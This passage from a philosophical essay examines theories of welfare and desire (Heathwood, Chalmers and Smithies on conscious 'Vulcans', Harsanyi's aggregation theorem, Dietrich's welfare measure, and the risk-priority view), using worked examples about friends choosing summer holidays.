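Heathwood supports the theory mostly by showing that it handles cases that are difficult for other desire theories. In the pizza case, Mara is attracted to having the slice and not to Theo's having it, so giving it away makes her worse off. Real cases are less simple. Suppose her attraction to having the slice has a strength of 8 and her attraction to Theo's having it a strength of 3. Eating it is still better for her. But if she would also feel guilty, and so have a desire of strength 6 not to have taken it, eating the slice comes to only 2, which is less than 3, so the generous choice is also better for her.

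People who value living up to their ideals may reject Heathwood's verdict on the simple case. They may think a generous life is better for the person who leads it, whether or not each generous act appeals to her. Heathwood can agree if she cares about generosity in a way that makes it attractive to her. If she only coolly believes she ought to be generous, he thinks she gains nothing from it.

Unlike Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, who seldom resists the urge to smoke, Heathwood's smoker always resists it. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly but acts every time on his desire not to smoke. In the behavioural sense he gets what he most wants at every moment, yet he would call the month terrible. If he then dies from a brain aneurysm unrelated to smoking, he never receives the later benefit for which he endured the month. On Heathwood's theory, the month was bad for him because not smoking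 never attracted him and his cravings went unsatisfied.

Compulsions raise a similar problem. Warren Quinn imagined a man, often called Radio Man, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning the radios on. Derek Parfit imagined giving someone a drug that makes them wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose. The dose is always available, and neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. A theory based on behavioural desire implies that Radio Man benefits each time he turns on a radio, and that the other person benefits from each dose. Heathwood's theory doesn't, as long as neither person finds what they are doing appealing.

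If the doses appeal to Parfit's addict, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits them. Because the drug has no side effects and the supply is endless, he thinks getting someone addicted is more like introducing them to a new food or hobby. Many people would still judge a life organised around a daily injection to be worse than their old one. Parfit's solution was to count "global" preferences, which concern a person's life as a whole. But someone may also prefer, all things considered, a life in which they die to save five strangers, so counting global preferences raises the trolley problem again.

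The last case is about a desire with great behavioural strength. Lois, a character of Fred Feldman's, overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She doesn't want to be eaten by one. She would give up almost anything else she wants that day to avoid it, and the lottery method would rank being eaten far below any ordinary afternoon. Her desire not to be eaten is satisfied, yet her visit is no better than if she had never heard the remark. Heathwood explains that she feels nothing about being eaten because she knows she is in no danger.

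### Judgement as a fourth candidate

Welfare might depend on a person's judgements about which life would be better, as well as on choice, attraction and pleasure. A person can judge one life better than another without feeling drawn to it or acting on the judgement. In Jack's case, all four diverge.

| What welfare might depend on | What it is | In Jack's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic states | Feeling good or bad | He enjoys the cigarette |
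| Felt desires | Feeling attraction or aversion | He craves the cigarette |
| Belief-like preferences | Judging that something is better or worse | He thinks he would be better off if he quit |
| Revealed preferences | Choosing something, or being disposed to choose it | He lights the cigarette |

There is a good case that each of the first three matters in its own right. The case for revealed preferences is weaker. People with locked-in syndrome can hardly move, so they can make very few choices, but things can matter to them as much as to anyone. We could count what they would choose if they could move, but then their welfare would depend on what they feel and believe, which those choices would only express.

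Choice also seems to matter less when the chooser has no feelings about the outcome. Heathwood imagines a being that plays chess extremely well and aims to win but doesn't care whether it does. It isn't excited by winning or bothered by losing. He thinks winning is good for this being only in the loose sense that an oil change is good for a car, and he compares the being to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He suspects that readers who disagree may be picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who has feelings but hides them.

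The chess player doesn't feel that winning is good and, on the natural reading of the example, doesn't believe that it is important. One might reply that pursuing a goal reliably is a minimal way of believing that it matters. If so, the player has belief-like preferences, and Heathwood's example doesn't isolate choice from belief. A being that consciously judges its goals to be important but feels nothing would be a harder test for his theory.

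### Phenumb and the philosophical Vulcans

Philosophers have described several such beings. In 1999 Peter Carruthers imagined Phenumb, a man who experiences pain but has no feelings connected with his desires. Carruthers argued that Phenumb has moral status, meaning that he matters for his own sake when others decide what to do. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes a more extreme case, philosophical Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. They see, think and act, and they may devote their lives to advancing science or helping those around them because they judge these goals important.

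No known human being is a Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, can't feel physical pain and feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings. Smithies warns against imagining Vulcans as people with weak feelings or as people who lack only bodily sensations. A motorcyclist under heavy anaesthetic can still feel pleased to have survived a crash, whereas a Vulcan can't feel pleased about anything and feels no desire.

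Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel, and nearly as serious as killing a human for that reason. He also argues from the case of a person whose pleasures and pains are all tiny. If this person matters about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how removing the last trace of feeling could make a huge moral difference. If the person matters only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range also matter less than others, which Chalmers finds obviously false.

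Someone who thinks that feeling is necessary could reply that any capacity for feeling gives a being full moral status. A very small difference in feeling could then decide whether a being has that status, but people with weak feelings wouldn't matter less than anyone else. The argument also leaves open how much such a person, or a Vulcan, stands to gain or lose, since two beings can have the same moral status even if one has much more at stake in a particular decision.

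Smithies doubts that our reaction to killing Vulcans shows that they have moral status. Destroying a rainforest to save an hour would also be monstrous, but on his view a rainforest matters only because of its effects on beings with welfare. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if it affected nobody else. This is a fair way to test whether Vulcans matter in themselves or only because of their effects on others, although we may not be able to picture someone who talks, works and has a family without thinking of an ordinary person.

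### What consciousness adds to motivation

Vulcans seem to have desires because they have goals and act on them. Chalmers adds that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking", which suggests that motivation doesn't require feeling. But Smithies points out that a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that behaves like a person but isn't conscious, could be motivated in the same way. He thinks nothing is good or bad for a zombie, and Chalmers is inclined to agree. If they are right, motivation isn't enough for welfare. Anyone who thinks Vulcans have welfare and zombies don't has to explain what consciousness adds to a Vulcan's motives, if not feeling.

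Luke Roelofs's answer, motivational sentientism, is that a being has moral status if it has the kind of consciousness that can motivate action. Such consciousness makes some outcome seem attractive or some action seem called for, so it gives the being reasons to act from its own point of view and doesn't just cause it to move. Others can act on those reasons on its behalf, and a being that understood this could sincerely ask them for help. Radio Man's urge doesn't seem to give him such reasons, but a craving does, and so might a conscious judgement that science is important.

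The state needn't lead to action. Someone who can't move still has reasons to want a pain to stop. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, who have desires about the weather but can't act, would also qualify.

As Smithies notes, Roelofs takes no official position on which kinds of consciousness can motivate in this way, so the view includes Vulcans only if judgement can motivate without feeling. Chalmers is sympathetic but worries that the view still excludes too many beings. He imagines "pure thinkers" who have a rich conscious life of mathematics and philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. Killing one seems to him comparable to killing a human, though he admits that even a pure thinker may be motivated to think.

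Smithies replies with a contrasting example, the Blob, which lies on the ocean floor. It has simple sensations and thoughts, such as "That is red", but is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. It is hard to say how anyone could make its life better or worse. The example is therefore a problem for the view that all conscious beings have welfare, but not for Roelofs, because nothing motivates the Blob.

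### Can a judgement make something good for a Vulcan?

Smithies takes a stricter position than Roelofs. He argues as follows.

1. A being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that justify its actions.
2. Attitudes of this kind justify actions only by disposing the being to feel pleasure in the thought of what it desires.
3. Vulcans are never disposed to feel pleasure.
4. So Vulcans have no welfare.

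Chalmers rejects the second premise. Smithies supports it with Radio Man, who is strongly motivated to turn on radios but seems to have no reason to. Chalmers thinks Radio Man may have a weak reason, and that Vulcans are very different anyway, because they act on judgements about what is important. Smithies replies that a judgement like this can't justify anything by itself. If a Vulcan has no good grounds for believing that science is important, the belief gives it no reason to do science. If it does have good grounds, the reason comes from those grounds by way of the belief. A feeling of pleasure can be a source of reasons because it needs no further grounds.

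As Chalmers points out, a similar argument would show that any justified belief, such as one about mathematics, needs something other than a belief to justify it. Chains of justification have to stop somewhere, and a direct intuition that something is valuable seems as good a place to stop as an intuition about numbers. This is a serious problem for Smithies, who needs to explain why pleasure can end the chain but an intuition about value can't.

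But even if Chalmers is right about reasons, it doesn't follow that a Vulcan gains anything by succeeding. Mara had a good reason to give Theo the last slice, and on Heathwood's view she was worse off for acting on it. A Vulcan who advances science because science is important may also act for a good reason without benefiting, though unlike Mara it gives up no pleasure. Chalmers says that Vulcans can also be motivated by self-interest, but this answers the objection only if they have interests, which Smithies denies.

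Chalmers says that his intuitions about moral status are often clearer than his intuitions about welfare, and he uses them as a guide to welfare. Both he and Smithies assume that a being has moral status if and only if things can go well or badly for it. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) instead explains moral status by a being's level of welfare rather than its capacity for welfare. Someone who drops Chalmers and Smithies's assumption can say that we should respect Vulcans as thinkers with their own projects, although their successes don't benefit them. This position keeps Chalmers's verdict that killing Vulcans is wrong, and it fits Heathwood's theory of welfare.

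Chalmers expects the dispute to have practical consequences for artificial intelligence. He thinks that AI systems might become conscious of thoughts or perceptions before they have any feelings, since engineers have a better idea of how to build something like thought than something like pleasure. If moral status requires feeling, it wouldn't matter for such a system's own sake how people treated it. If it doesn't, as Chalmers believes, treating these systems as tools could do enormous harm.

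### Pleasure or attraction

Hedonists think that pleasure is the only thing that is good for anyone in itself, and displeasure the only thing that is bad. They reply to the Vulcan example that a Vulcan's discoveries do it no good because they bring it no pleasure. Heathwood's theory has the same result because nothing attracts a Vulcan. Smithies agrees, but he isn't a hedonist. He thinks the capacity for pleasure is necessary for welfare, but he doesn't think welfare consists only of pleasure.

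Hedonists and Heathwood disagree about people who don't know what has happened. Suppose the fan's team wins while she is on an expedition, and she never finds out. She was attracted to their winning, so on Heathwood's theory she has gained something, but she gets no pleasure from it. If someone falsely tells her that they won, she gets the pleasure even though they didn't win.

| Does the person benefit? | If welfare is getting what one would choose | If welfare is getting what attracts one | If welfare is pleasure |
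|---|---|---|---|
| Mara gives away the slice she craves | Yes | No | No |
| The fan's team wins without her knowing | Yes | Yes | No |
| The fan falsely believes that her team won | No | No | Yes |
| A Vulcan's experiment succeeds | Yes | No | No |

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of cases like that of the deceived fan. In Robert Nozick's version, a machine can give people any experiences they like while their lives are an illusion. Smithies and Chalmers both think that two people with identical experiences can differ in welfare if only one is deceived.

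A drug that someone craves but no longer enjoys raises a problem for Heathwood instead. The hedonist can say that the drug does the person little good, while Heathwood's theory seems to count the dose as a benefit in proportion to the craving. But he also thinks that people take pleasure in anything that still attracts them when they believe they have it. So he could say that the attraction ends when the dose arrives, and that satisfying a desire the person no longer has doesn't benefit them. This reply requires counting only desires that last until they are satisfied, and the four cases don't test that restriction.

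### Choice as evidence of welfare

We can still use choices to guide decisions, partly because people have authority over their own lives. If Mara wants to give her slice away, Theo shouldn't force it on her just because he has calculated that she would gain more from eating it. Her authority is a good reason to let her decide, but it doesn't show that her decision made her better off. It also isn't always clear that this authority belongs to a person's choices. Jack keeps choosing cigarettes, but he has sought help to quit, and a doctor who helps him is respecting his judgement.

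Another reason is that we can observe choices but have to guess at feelings. Heathwood answers that making welfare easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. The repairs that a choice-based theory needs also remove much of this advantage, because we have to know what the customer believed to set aside the order of gin and gasoline, and why Mara gave the slice away to set aside her generosity. Harriet Baber, who defends a choice-based theory that excludes choices made from a sense of moral obligation, concedes that it may be difficult to tell moral motives from others.

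We can avoid most of these difficulties by treating choice as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists in. People usually know their own tastes and care how their lives go, so what someone picks from a menu is good evidence of what they will enjoy. The evidence is weaker if they misunderstood the options, acted from duty or compulsion, or chose between gambles because of fear of the gamble rather than the value of the outcomes.

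Suppose Mara turns down a free week at the lake to look after a sick relative. She longs for the lake throughout but would make the same choice again. If her welfare consists in getting what she chooses, she is better off at home and has given up nothing. If her choice is only evidence of her welfare, we can ask why she made it and weigh her longing against it. We can then admire her decision and leave it to her, while still counting the missed week as a loss to her.

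## Does adding up the utilities behind risky choices add up welfare?

Counting the missed week as a loss to Mara matters most when helping her means not helping someone else. Suppose a charity can improve either her summer or Theo's, but not both. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. As Greaves points out, the classical utilitarians hardly argued for adding welfare up. Bentham told his readers to add up the good an act does to each person and subtract the harm, but he never explained why adding is the right method. Harsanyi claimed to supply the missing argument, based on choices between gambles.

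### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about gambles whose outcomes describe everyone's situation, such as "Mara goes to the lake and Theo stays at home". Each person ranks these gambles, and a social ranking orders them from worse to better overall. Harsanyi made three assumptions.

1. Each person's ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The social ranking meets them too.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high socially. If someone also finds it better, it ranks higher.

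Economists call the assumption about unanimity the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies to people's prospects before chance has decided the outcome.

It follows that the social ranking orders gambles by the expected value of a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities:

*V* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *V* is the social value of an outcome, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the people's utilities for it, and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are positive weights.

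Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs very little mathematics. We can adapt it to Mara and Theo. Let the social value be 0 if both stay at home, 1 if both travel, *m* if only Mara travels, and *t* if only Theo travels.

Suppose only Mara goes to the lake. She finds this exactly as good as a 70% chance of travelling, and Theo stays home either way, so the choice makes no difference to him. By the Pareto principle, the two options are equally good socially, so sending only Mara to the lake is worth 0.7*m*. By the same reasoning, sending only Theo is worth 0.5*t*.

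We can find the value of sending both by comparing two coin tosses. In the joint toss, both go to the lake on heads and both stay at home on tails. In the split toss, Mara goes on heads and Theo goes on tails. Each of them has an even chance of the lake in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the tosses must be equally good socially. The joint toss is worth half the value of sending both. The split toss is worth half of 0.7*m* plus half of 0.5*t*. Sending both must therefore be worth 0.7*m* + 0.5*t*, a weighted sum of their utilities for the lake. The same steps work for any other pair of summers.

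This proof assumes that any summer for Mara can be combined with any summer for Theo. Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless, since an ethical theory can rank combinations that never occur in practice.

The two tosses also show why some people reject Harsanyi's premises. The joint toss always leaves Mara and Theo equal, while the split toss always leaves one worse off than the other. Anyone who cares about equality in the final result may prefer the joint toss, and therefore reject the Pareto principle for gambles. Others care more about giving people a fair chance. If sending Mara is as good as sending Theo, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than picking Mara. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves out the fairness of the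 toss. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, describe these as the two main ways of resisting the theorem. Even if we grant all of Harsanyi's assumptions, it isn't clear that we are adding up welfare.

### Who gets the better summer?

The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, utilitarians have never really settled on a practical way to compare different people's utilities. The next section discusses the options. For now, we assume that both scales run from 0 to 1 and count equally.

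Let us also suppose that staying at home is equally bad for Mara and Theo, that travelling is equally good for them, and that both are right when they say the lake is halfway between the two. They then differ only in their attitudes to risk.

| The charity can move one person | Mara's gain in vNM utility | Theo's gain in vNM utility | Each person's gain by their own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| From home to the lake | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
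| From the lake to a month of travelling | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the charity maximises the sum of vNM utilities, it will choose Mara when both are at home and Theo when both are at the lake, even though the two would gain equally in each case. Nobody is gambling, and the charity knows exactly what each person will get.

No choice of weights fixes this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. So sending only Mara to the lake must be as good as sending only Theo, which requires 0.7*m* = 0.5*t*, or *t* = 1.4*m*. But Mara travelling alone must also be as good as Theo travelling alone, which requires *m* = *t* and so contradicts the first requirement.

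The problem is general. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if we add impartiality to Harsanyi's premises, everyone's utility must depend on their welfare in the same way. Everyone must then have the same attitude to risks in their own welfare, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit is incredible.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

If everyone shared Mara's attitude to risk, the conflict with impartiality would disappear, but Harsanyi's sum would still not be a sum of welfare. Moving someone from home to the lake would add 0.7 to the sum, and moving someone from the lake to travelling would add only 0.3, although both moves increase welfare equally. Sending two people to the lake would therefore give a sum of 1.4, while sending one travelling and leaving the other at home would give 1, even though total welfare would be the same. Ranking outcomes by this sum is prioritarianism, the view that a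 benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it.

Amartya Sen raised this problem in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed it in 1991. They argued that the theorem supports a sum of vNM utilities but does not connect those utilities with welfare. The economist John Roemer was harsher, saying that Harsanyi had confused a mathematical sum with utilitarianism.

A utilitarian could close the gap by arguing that the right attitude to risks in welfare is neutral. The philosopher John Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis. On this view, one prospect is at least as good for someone as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as high. The hypothesis seems implausible, because it implies that staking all their welfare on a coin toss for double or nothing is just as good for a person as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for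 it, that if impartiality requires us to assign everyone the same attitude to risk, neutrality is the natural choice because it favours neither caution nor boldness. But neutrality would mean that a 60% chance of travelling is better for Mara than the lake, although she would turn that chance down.

Greaves, who calls the Sen–Weymark critique a "semantic storm in a teacup", defends Harsanyi differently. She argues, tentatively, that utilitarians before the 1940s hadn't settled which quantity they meant by amounts of well-being, just as a warehouse worker might call one box "twice the size" of another without having settled on a measure of size. If so, Harsanyi had no other precise quantity to confuse with vNM utility. On this reading, he made a vague doctrine precise and then argued that the precise version was true.

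This is a good answer to Roemer's charge of confusion, but the conflict with impartiality remains. We derived that conflict by assuming only that home, the lake and travelling are each as good for Mara as for Theo. We never had to say how much better one summer is than another, so the conflict arises whether or not such amounts have an independent meaning.

Greaves can avoid this problem because she reads the individual rankings as rankings of what is better for each person, whereas Harsanyi mostly treated them as people's preferences. What is better for Mara needn't follow her caution, so her utility for the lake in Harsanyi's sum could be 0.5. The sum might then measure welfare, but it would no longer use the utilities behind her choices.

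### Dietrich's measure of welfare

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, agrees with Sen and Weymark that vNM utility isn't welfare, but he thinks their side needs an alternative that economists can measure. He uses three working hypotheses to try to derive welfare from the same choices between gambles that give us vNM utility.

**Constant intrinsic risk attitude** means that a person's attitude to risk stays the same when every possible result improves by the same amount of welfare. If an even chance of 1 or 2 units of welfare is as good as 1.4 for certain, an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. Alaoui and Penta's argument for exponential curves uses a similar condition.

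**Full range.** There is no limit to how good or bad a situation can be for a person.

**Normalisation.** We set a person's welfare to 0 at a reference situation, such as the poverty line, and choose the unit so that a small improvement in their circumstances from there adds welfare at a rate of 1.

Dietrich thinks the first hypothesis is much more plausible for welfare than for money. An even chance of ending up with nothing or $10,000 is a serious risk, while an even chance of ending up with $100,000 or $110,000 is a minor one. A person's caution about money should therefore change as they get richer, even if their caution about welfare doesn't.

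Together the hypotheses imply that

*W* = log(*ρU* + 1) / *ρ*

Here *W* is welfare, *U* is vNM utility with its zero and unit fixed at the same reference situation, and *ρ* is the person's attitude to risks in welfare, which is negative if they are cautious and positive if they are bold. If *ρ* is 0, welfare and vNM utility are the same.

The full-range hypothesis makes it possible to find *ρ* from gambles alone, even though a cautious Mara and a neutral Mara can make the same choices. If welfare has no upper limit but a person's vNM utility does, the limit must come from their caution. The lower that limit, the more cautious they are. Similarly, if welfare has no lower limit but their utility does, that limit must come from boldness.

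The method works only if utility has no limit in at least one direction, so three summers aren't enough. Suppose we ask Mara about ever better and ever worse summers and find that, with home at 0 and travelling at 1, her utilities have no lower limit but never rise above 1.225. She then wouldn't give up her month of travelling for a gamble between home and a prize, however wonderful, unless she had at least an 82% chance of winning.

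Home is then 1.225 below the limit, the lake 0.525 below it and travelling 0.225 below it. Each step up leaves her three-sevenths as far from the limit as before. Dietrich's formula counts two steps as equal gains in welfare if they shrink this distance by the same proportion, so the lake is exactly halfway between home and travelling, as Mara reported. If Theo's utilities have no limit in either direction, *ρ* is 0 and the lake is halfway for him too.

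But this agreement depends on the limit, which we chose to make the example work. If Mara's limit were 10, the same answers about the three summers would put the lake at about 0.69. The method's figure for her welfare at the lake therefore depends on what she would risk for summers far better than any she can imagine. If there really is a limit to how good a summer can be for her, the method will wrongly count that limit as caution.

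In practice, Dietrich suggests fitting a standard curve to people's choices and calculating the limit from the curve. With one widely used family of curves for money, welfare comes out as the logarithm of wealth, however averse to risk people are. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 is then as great a gain as going from $20,000 to $40,000. This holds even for someone who values gambles at their average payoff in dollars, because the method classifies them as risk-seeking about welfare. The logarithmic result comes largely from the full-range hypothesis, which implies that welfare falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

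If we accept the measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports a moral theory other than utilitarianism. Dietrich shows that adding up vNM utilities amounts to prioritarianism when everyone is equally cautious about welfare, and he finds it ironic that Harsanyi, a committed utilitarian, argued for it. When attitudes differ, as Mara's and Theo's do, the extra weight given to a gain also depends on who receives it. Dietrich thinks utilitarians should add up *W* instead. The charity would then have no reason to favour Mara or Theo if their units match.

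### Adding up welfare when there is risk

Adding up *W* becomes harder once the charity has to choose between gambles. Suppose it is helping two people exactly like Mara. It can send both to the lake or enter them in a joint draw, with a 60% chance that both travel and a 40% chance that both stay at home. If the charity maximises expected total welfare, it will choose the draw, which has an expected total of 1.2 compared with 1 for the lake, even though both would prefer the lake.

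The charity could instead work out the certain level of welfare that each person would find as good as the draw. For someone like Mara this is about 0.4, less than the lake's 0.5, so the charity would choose the lake. This method never overrules a unanimous preference, but the charity's own choices may then violate expected utility theory. Dietrich says utilitarians can keep either the Pareto principle or social rationality.

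Dietrich proposes a third option, risk-impartial utilitarianism, in which society adds up welfare and then applies the average of its members' attitudes to risk. This seems fairer than imposing neutrality on cautious people, but his definition applies their caution to total welfare, which grows with the number of people. Each of our two people would swap the lake for a 70% chance of travelling, but the charity would need a chance of about 84% before it swapped for both of them. With ten such people, it would need more than 99.9%. It would therefore turn down gambles that everyone wants. Applying the same caution to average welfare would avoid this problem.

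### Should attitudes to risk count when nothing is at risk?

Dietrich removes risk attitudes from the sum mainly because they seem irrelevant when the charity knows what each person will get. Fleurbaey and Zuber call a similar idea informational parsimony. Much of cost-benefit analysis and the theory of fair division already relies on it, since economists often compare people's situations without asking how they would gamble. But Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that it conflicts with two other principles. Applied to Mara and Theo, the three principles are as follows.

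- **Informational parsimony:** When there is no risk, Mara and Theo are equally well off if they have the same summer, because they rank the summers in the same way.
- **Respect for preferences:** One prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if they find it at least as good.
- **Statewise dominance:** If Mara's result is at least as good as Theo's whatever happens, her prospect is at least as good as his.

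Suppose the same draw gives both of them a 70% chance of travelling and otherwise leaves them at home. Whatever happens, they get the same summer, so by parsimony they end up equally well off. By dominance, the draw must be as good for Mara as it is for Theo. The lake is also as good for her as it is for him. Since Mara finds the draw as good as the lake, the two must be equally good for Theo. But Theo prefers the draw, so respect for preferences requires it to be better for him.

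As Fleurbaey and Zuber state it, parsimony is stronger than the idea that motivates it. It implies that two people who rank the summers in the same order are equally well off at the lake, even if one thinks it almost as good as travelling and the other thinks it hardly better than home. A critic could reject parsimony for this reason without thinking that attitudes to risk matter. But the conflict remains even if we require only that people who get equal welfare from every summer are equally well off when they have the same one. We assumed that Mara and Theo get equal welfare from every summer, so the argument still works.

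We therefore have to give up something, and Fleurbaey and Zuber think that dropping dominance is the least attractive option. Suppose a cautious woman, whose utility is the square root of her income, has an even chance of getting $10,000 or $40,000. A risk-neutral man gets $9,000 when she gets $10,000, and $37,000 when she gets $40,000. She would accept $22,500 for certain in place of her gamble, and he would accept $23,000 in place of his. If we compare them by these sums, she is worse off, even though she will have more money than he does whatever happens.

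A government that made comparisons this way might fund a programme to teach future people to worry less about risk, even if the cost left all of them poorer however the risks turned out. Once the uncertainty was over, the government would consider the programme a mistake, and it could have known this in advance.

Another option is to evaluate everyone's prospects with a common utility function instead of their own attitudes to risk. This can seem disrespectful, and it could greatly overestimate how well off a cautious person is when they face a serious chance of loss. Fleurbaey and Zuber still find it reasonable, because cautious people may simply think more about threats than opportunities, and this difference in reasoning needn't affect how well off they are.

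The remaining option is to let attitudes to risk count even when there is no risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this reasonable too, if we treat caution as a burden. A cautious person who has been lucky would then count as worse off than an equally lucky bold person. Our scales from 0 to 1 do the opposite, putting Mara at 0.7 and Theo at 0.5 when both are at the lake.

It is hard to see what burden Mara would bear once her place is certain. If she spent weeks worrying, her summer was not as good as Theo's, and we should count the worry itself. If she dislikes leaving things to chance but feels no anxiety, nothing seems to make her week at the lake worse than his.

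### Giving priority according to attitude to risk

Attitudes to risk could also affect whose gain matters more without affecting how well off anyone is. Dietrich notes that Pietro Cibinel defends a theory of this kind, the risk-priority view. Its supporters accept that welfare can be measured and compared without gambles. They also accept Harsanyi's sum of vNM utilities, but they treat each person's utility as a measure of how much that person's welfare matters morally. Ordinary prioritarians give the same extra weight to anyone at a given low level of welfare, whereas on the risk-priority view the weight also depends on the person's attitude to risk.

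The view needs a rule for comparing people with different attitudes to risk. One proposal picks out a moderately bad level of welfare and a moderately good one. Below the bad level, a cautious person's gains count most; between the two levels, a neutral person's do; and above the good level, a bold person's do. The rationale is that cautious people care especially about avoiding the worst outcomes, and bold people about reaching the best.

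Suppose Alda is bold, Bruno is cautious, the moderately bad level is 2 and the moderately good level is 6. In Dire Circumstances, both are at 1, and we can raise one of them to 2. In Favourable Circumstances, both are at 6, and we can raise one of them to 7. Neither has gambled or knows that help is coming. On the risk-priority view, we should help Bruno in Dire Circumstances and Alda in Favourable Circumstances.

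This resembles the charity's choices between Mara and Theo, but the rule for comparing people makes a difference. A summer at home is dull but not terrible. If home, the lake and travelling all lie between the moderately bad and moderately good levels, Theo's gains count for more in both cases because he is neutral about risk.

One argument for the view appeals to what we can justify to each person. Suppose Alda and Bruno are equally badly off, each because of a risky policy, but Alda wanted hers and Bruno opposed his. Bruno seems to have a complaint that Alda lacks. To extend the argument to cases without risk, a supporter asks which general plan Alda and Bruno would accept if each had an equal chance of ending up in either set of circumstances.

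| Plan | Alda's prospects | Bruno's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin to decide whom to help | 1, 2, 6 or 7, with equal chances | 1, 2, 6 or 7, with equal chances |
| Help Bruno in Dire Circumstances and Alda in Favourable Circumstances | 1 or 7, with equal chances | 2 or 6, with equal chances |

Average welfare is 4 throughout. Alda prefers the risk-priority plan because it gives her more risk, and Bruno prefers it because it gives him less. If we then face Dire Circumstances and help Bruno, we can tell Alda that this was part of a plan she had no reason to reject.

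The argument relies on the chances being equal. If Dire Circumstances are nine times as likely, Alda's average falls from 2 under the coin toss to 1.6 under the risk-priority plan, while Bruno's rises to 2.4. Alda then has good reason to object, unless she is very bold. A plan for a world where hardship is much more common than comfort would therefore need different priorities.

The argument may show that Alda and Bruno should agree to the plan before they know their circumstances, but it doesn't obviously follow that, once they are both at 1, raising Bruno produces a better outcome than raising Alda. Supporters reply that a moral ranking of outcomes just is a general plan for choosing among them. This won't convince someone who thinks of the ranking as a judgement about the outcomes themselves.

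The other main argument appeals to responsibility. Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which results from a gamble a person chose, from brute luck, which doesn't. If Alda is badly off because she chose a gamble and lost, and Bruno is badly off through no choice of his own, we should help Bruno first.

Suppose a storm is coming, and lightning has a 50% chance of striking each of them even if they stay indoors. Bruno stays in. Alda goes surfing, which raises her chance to 75%. Lightning strikes both, and we can treat only one of them. Supporters of the risk-priority view think we should treat Bruno because Alda chose to run more risk than he did, even if we later learn that the lightning would have struck her indoors too. They treat having an attitude to risk as the same kind of choice. On this view, a bold person accepts a higher chance of ending up badly off over their life, so they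 have a weaker claim to help if that happens, even if the cause was a rock falling through the roof.

The last step is difficult to accept. A bold person who has never had the chance to gamble hasn't run any extra risk, and it seems unfair to penalize them for a gamble they would have taken. People also don't always choose how bold they are. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, made healthy volunteers gamble more, and people with damage to the amygdala were much less averse to losses. Boldness caused by a drug is a poor reason to treat a patient last.

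Supporters of the risk-priority view also accept that they have to give up Outcome Anonymity, the principle we have been calling impartiality. They even have to accept that giving the larger benefit can be worse. If we could raise Alda from 1 to 2.1 or Bruno from 1 to 2, the view may require us to help Bruno, although both start at the same level and Alda would gain more.

Supporters answer that they are still impartial between people, because Alda and Bruno would swap priority if they swapped attitudes to risk. The view therefore doesn't favour anyone for who they are, but attitude to risk may still be a bad reason to favour someone. Dietrich thinks rewarding people for being cautious is ethically unjustified.

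Even a charity that accepted the view couldn't apply it to Mara using only her gambles. She would make the same choices whether she were cautious and put the lake at 0.5 or bold and put it at 0.8. If she were in serious hardship, she would have priority over Theo only in the first case.

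## How can different agents' desires be put on one scale?

So far we have run everyone's scale from 0 to 1 and counted the scales equally. The case of Iris, a third friend, shows how much this matters. She makes the same choices as Theo, including between gambles, so the lottery method gives her the same numbers: 0 for a summer at home, 0.5 for the lake and 1 for a month of travelling. But her feelings span only a tenth of the range that his do. Home makes Theo miserable and travelling delights him, while Iris finds home a little dull and travelling rather nice.

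Suppose the charity can either send Theo from home to the lake or send Iris from home to a month of travelling. If we measure each person's desires on their own scale from 0 to 1, Theo would gain 0.5 and Iris would gain 1, so the charity should help Iris. If we instead measure both by how strongly they feel their desires, with Theo's whole range as the unit, he would gain 0.5 and she would gain 0.1, so it should help Theo.

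*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) distinguishes comparisons of levels from comparisons of gains. Whether Theo at the lake is better off than Iris on her travels is a question about levels, but the charity needs to compare gains. Greaves and Lederman think that some comparisons of both kinds are obviously true. For example, a donor who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from it. If welfare depends on preferences, it is hard to explain what makes this true, because each person's preferences form a separate ranking.

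### Scaling by range

Range normalisation gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1:

*r*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − *u*(worst)) / (*u*(best) − *u*(worst))

Here *u* can be any vNM utility function that fits the person's choices. Replacing *u* with *au* + *b* multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by *a*, so *r* stays the same whatever zero and unit are chosen for *u*.

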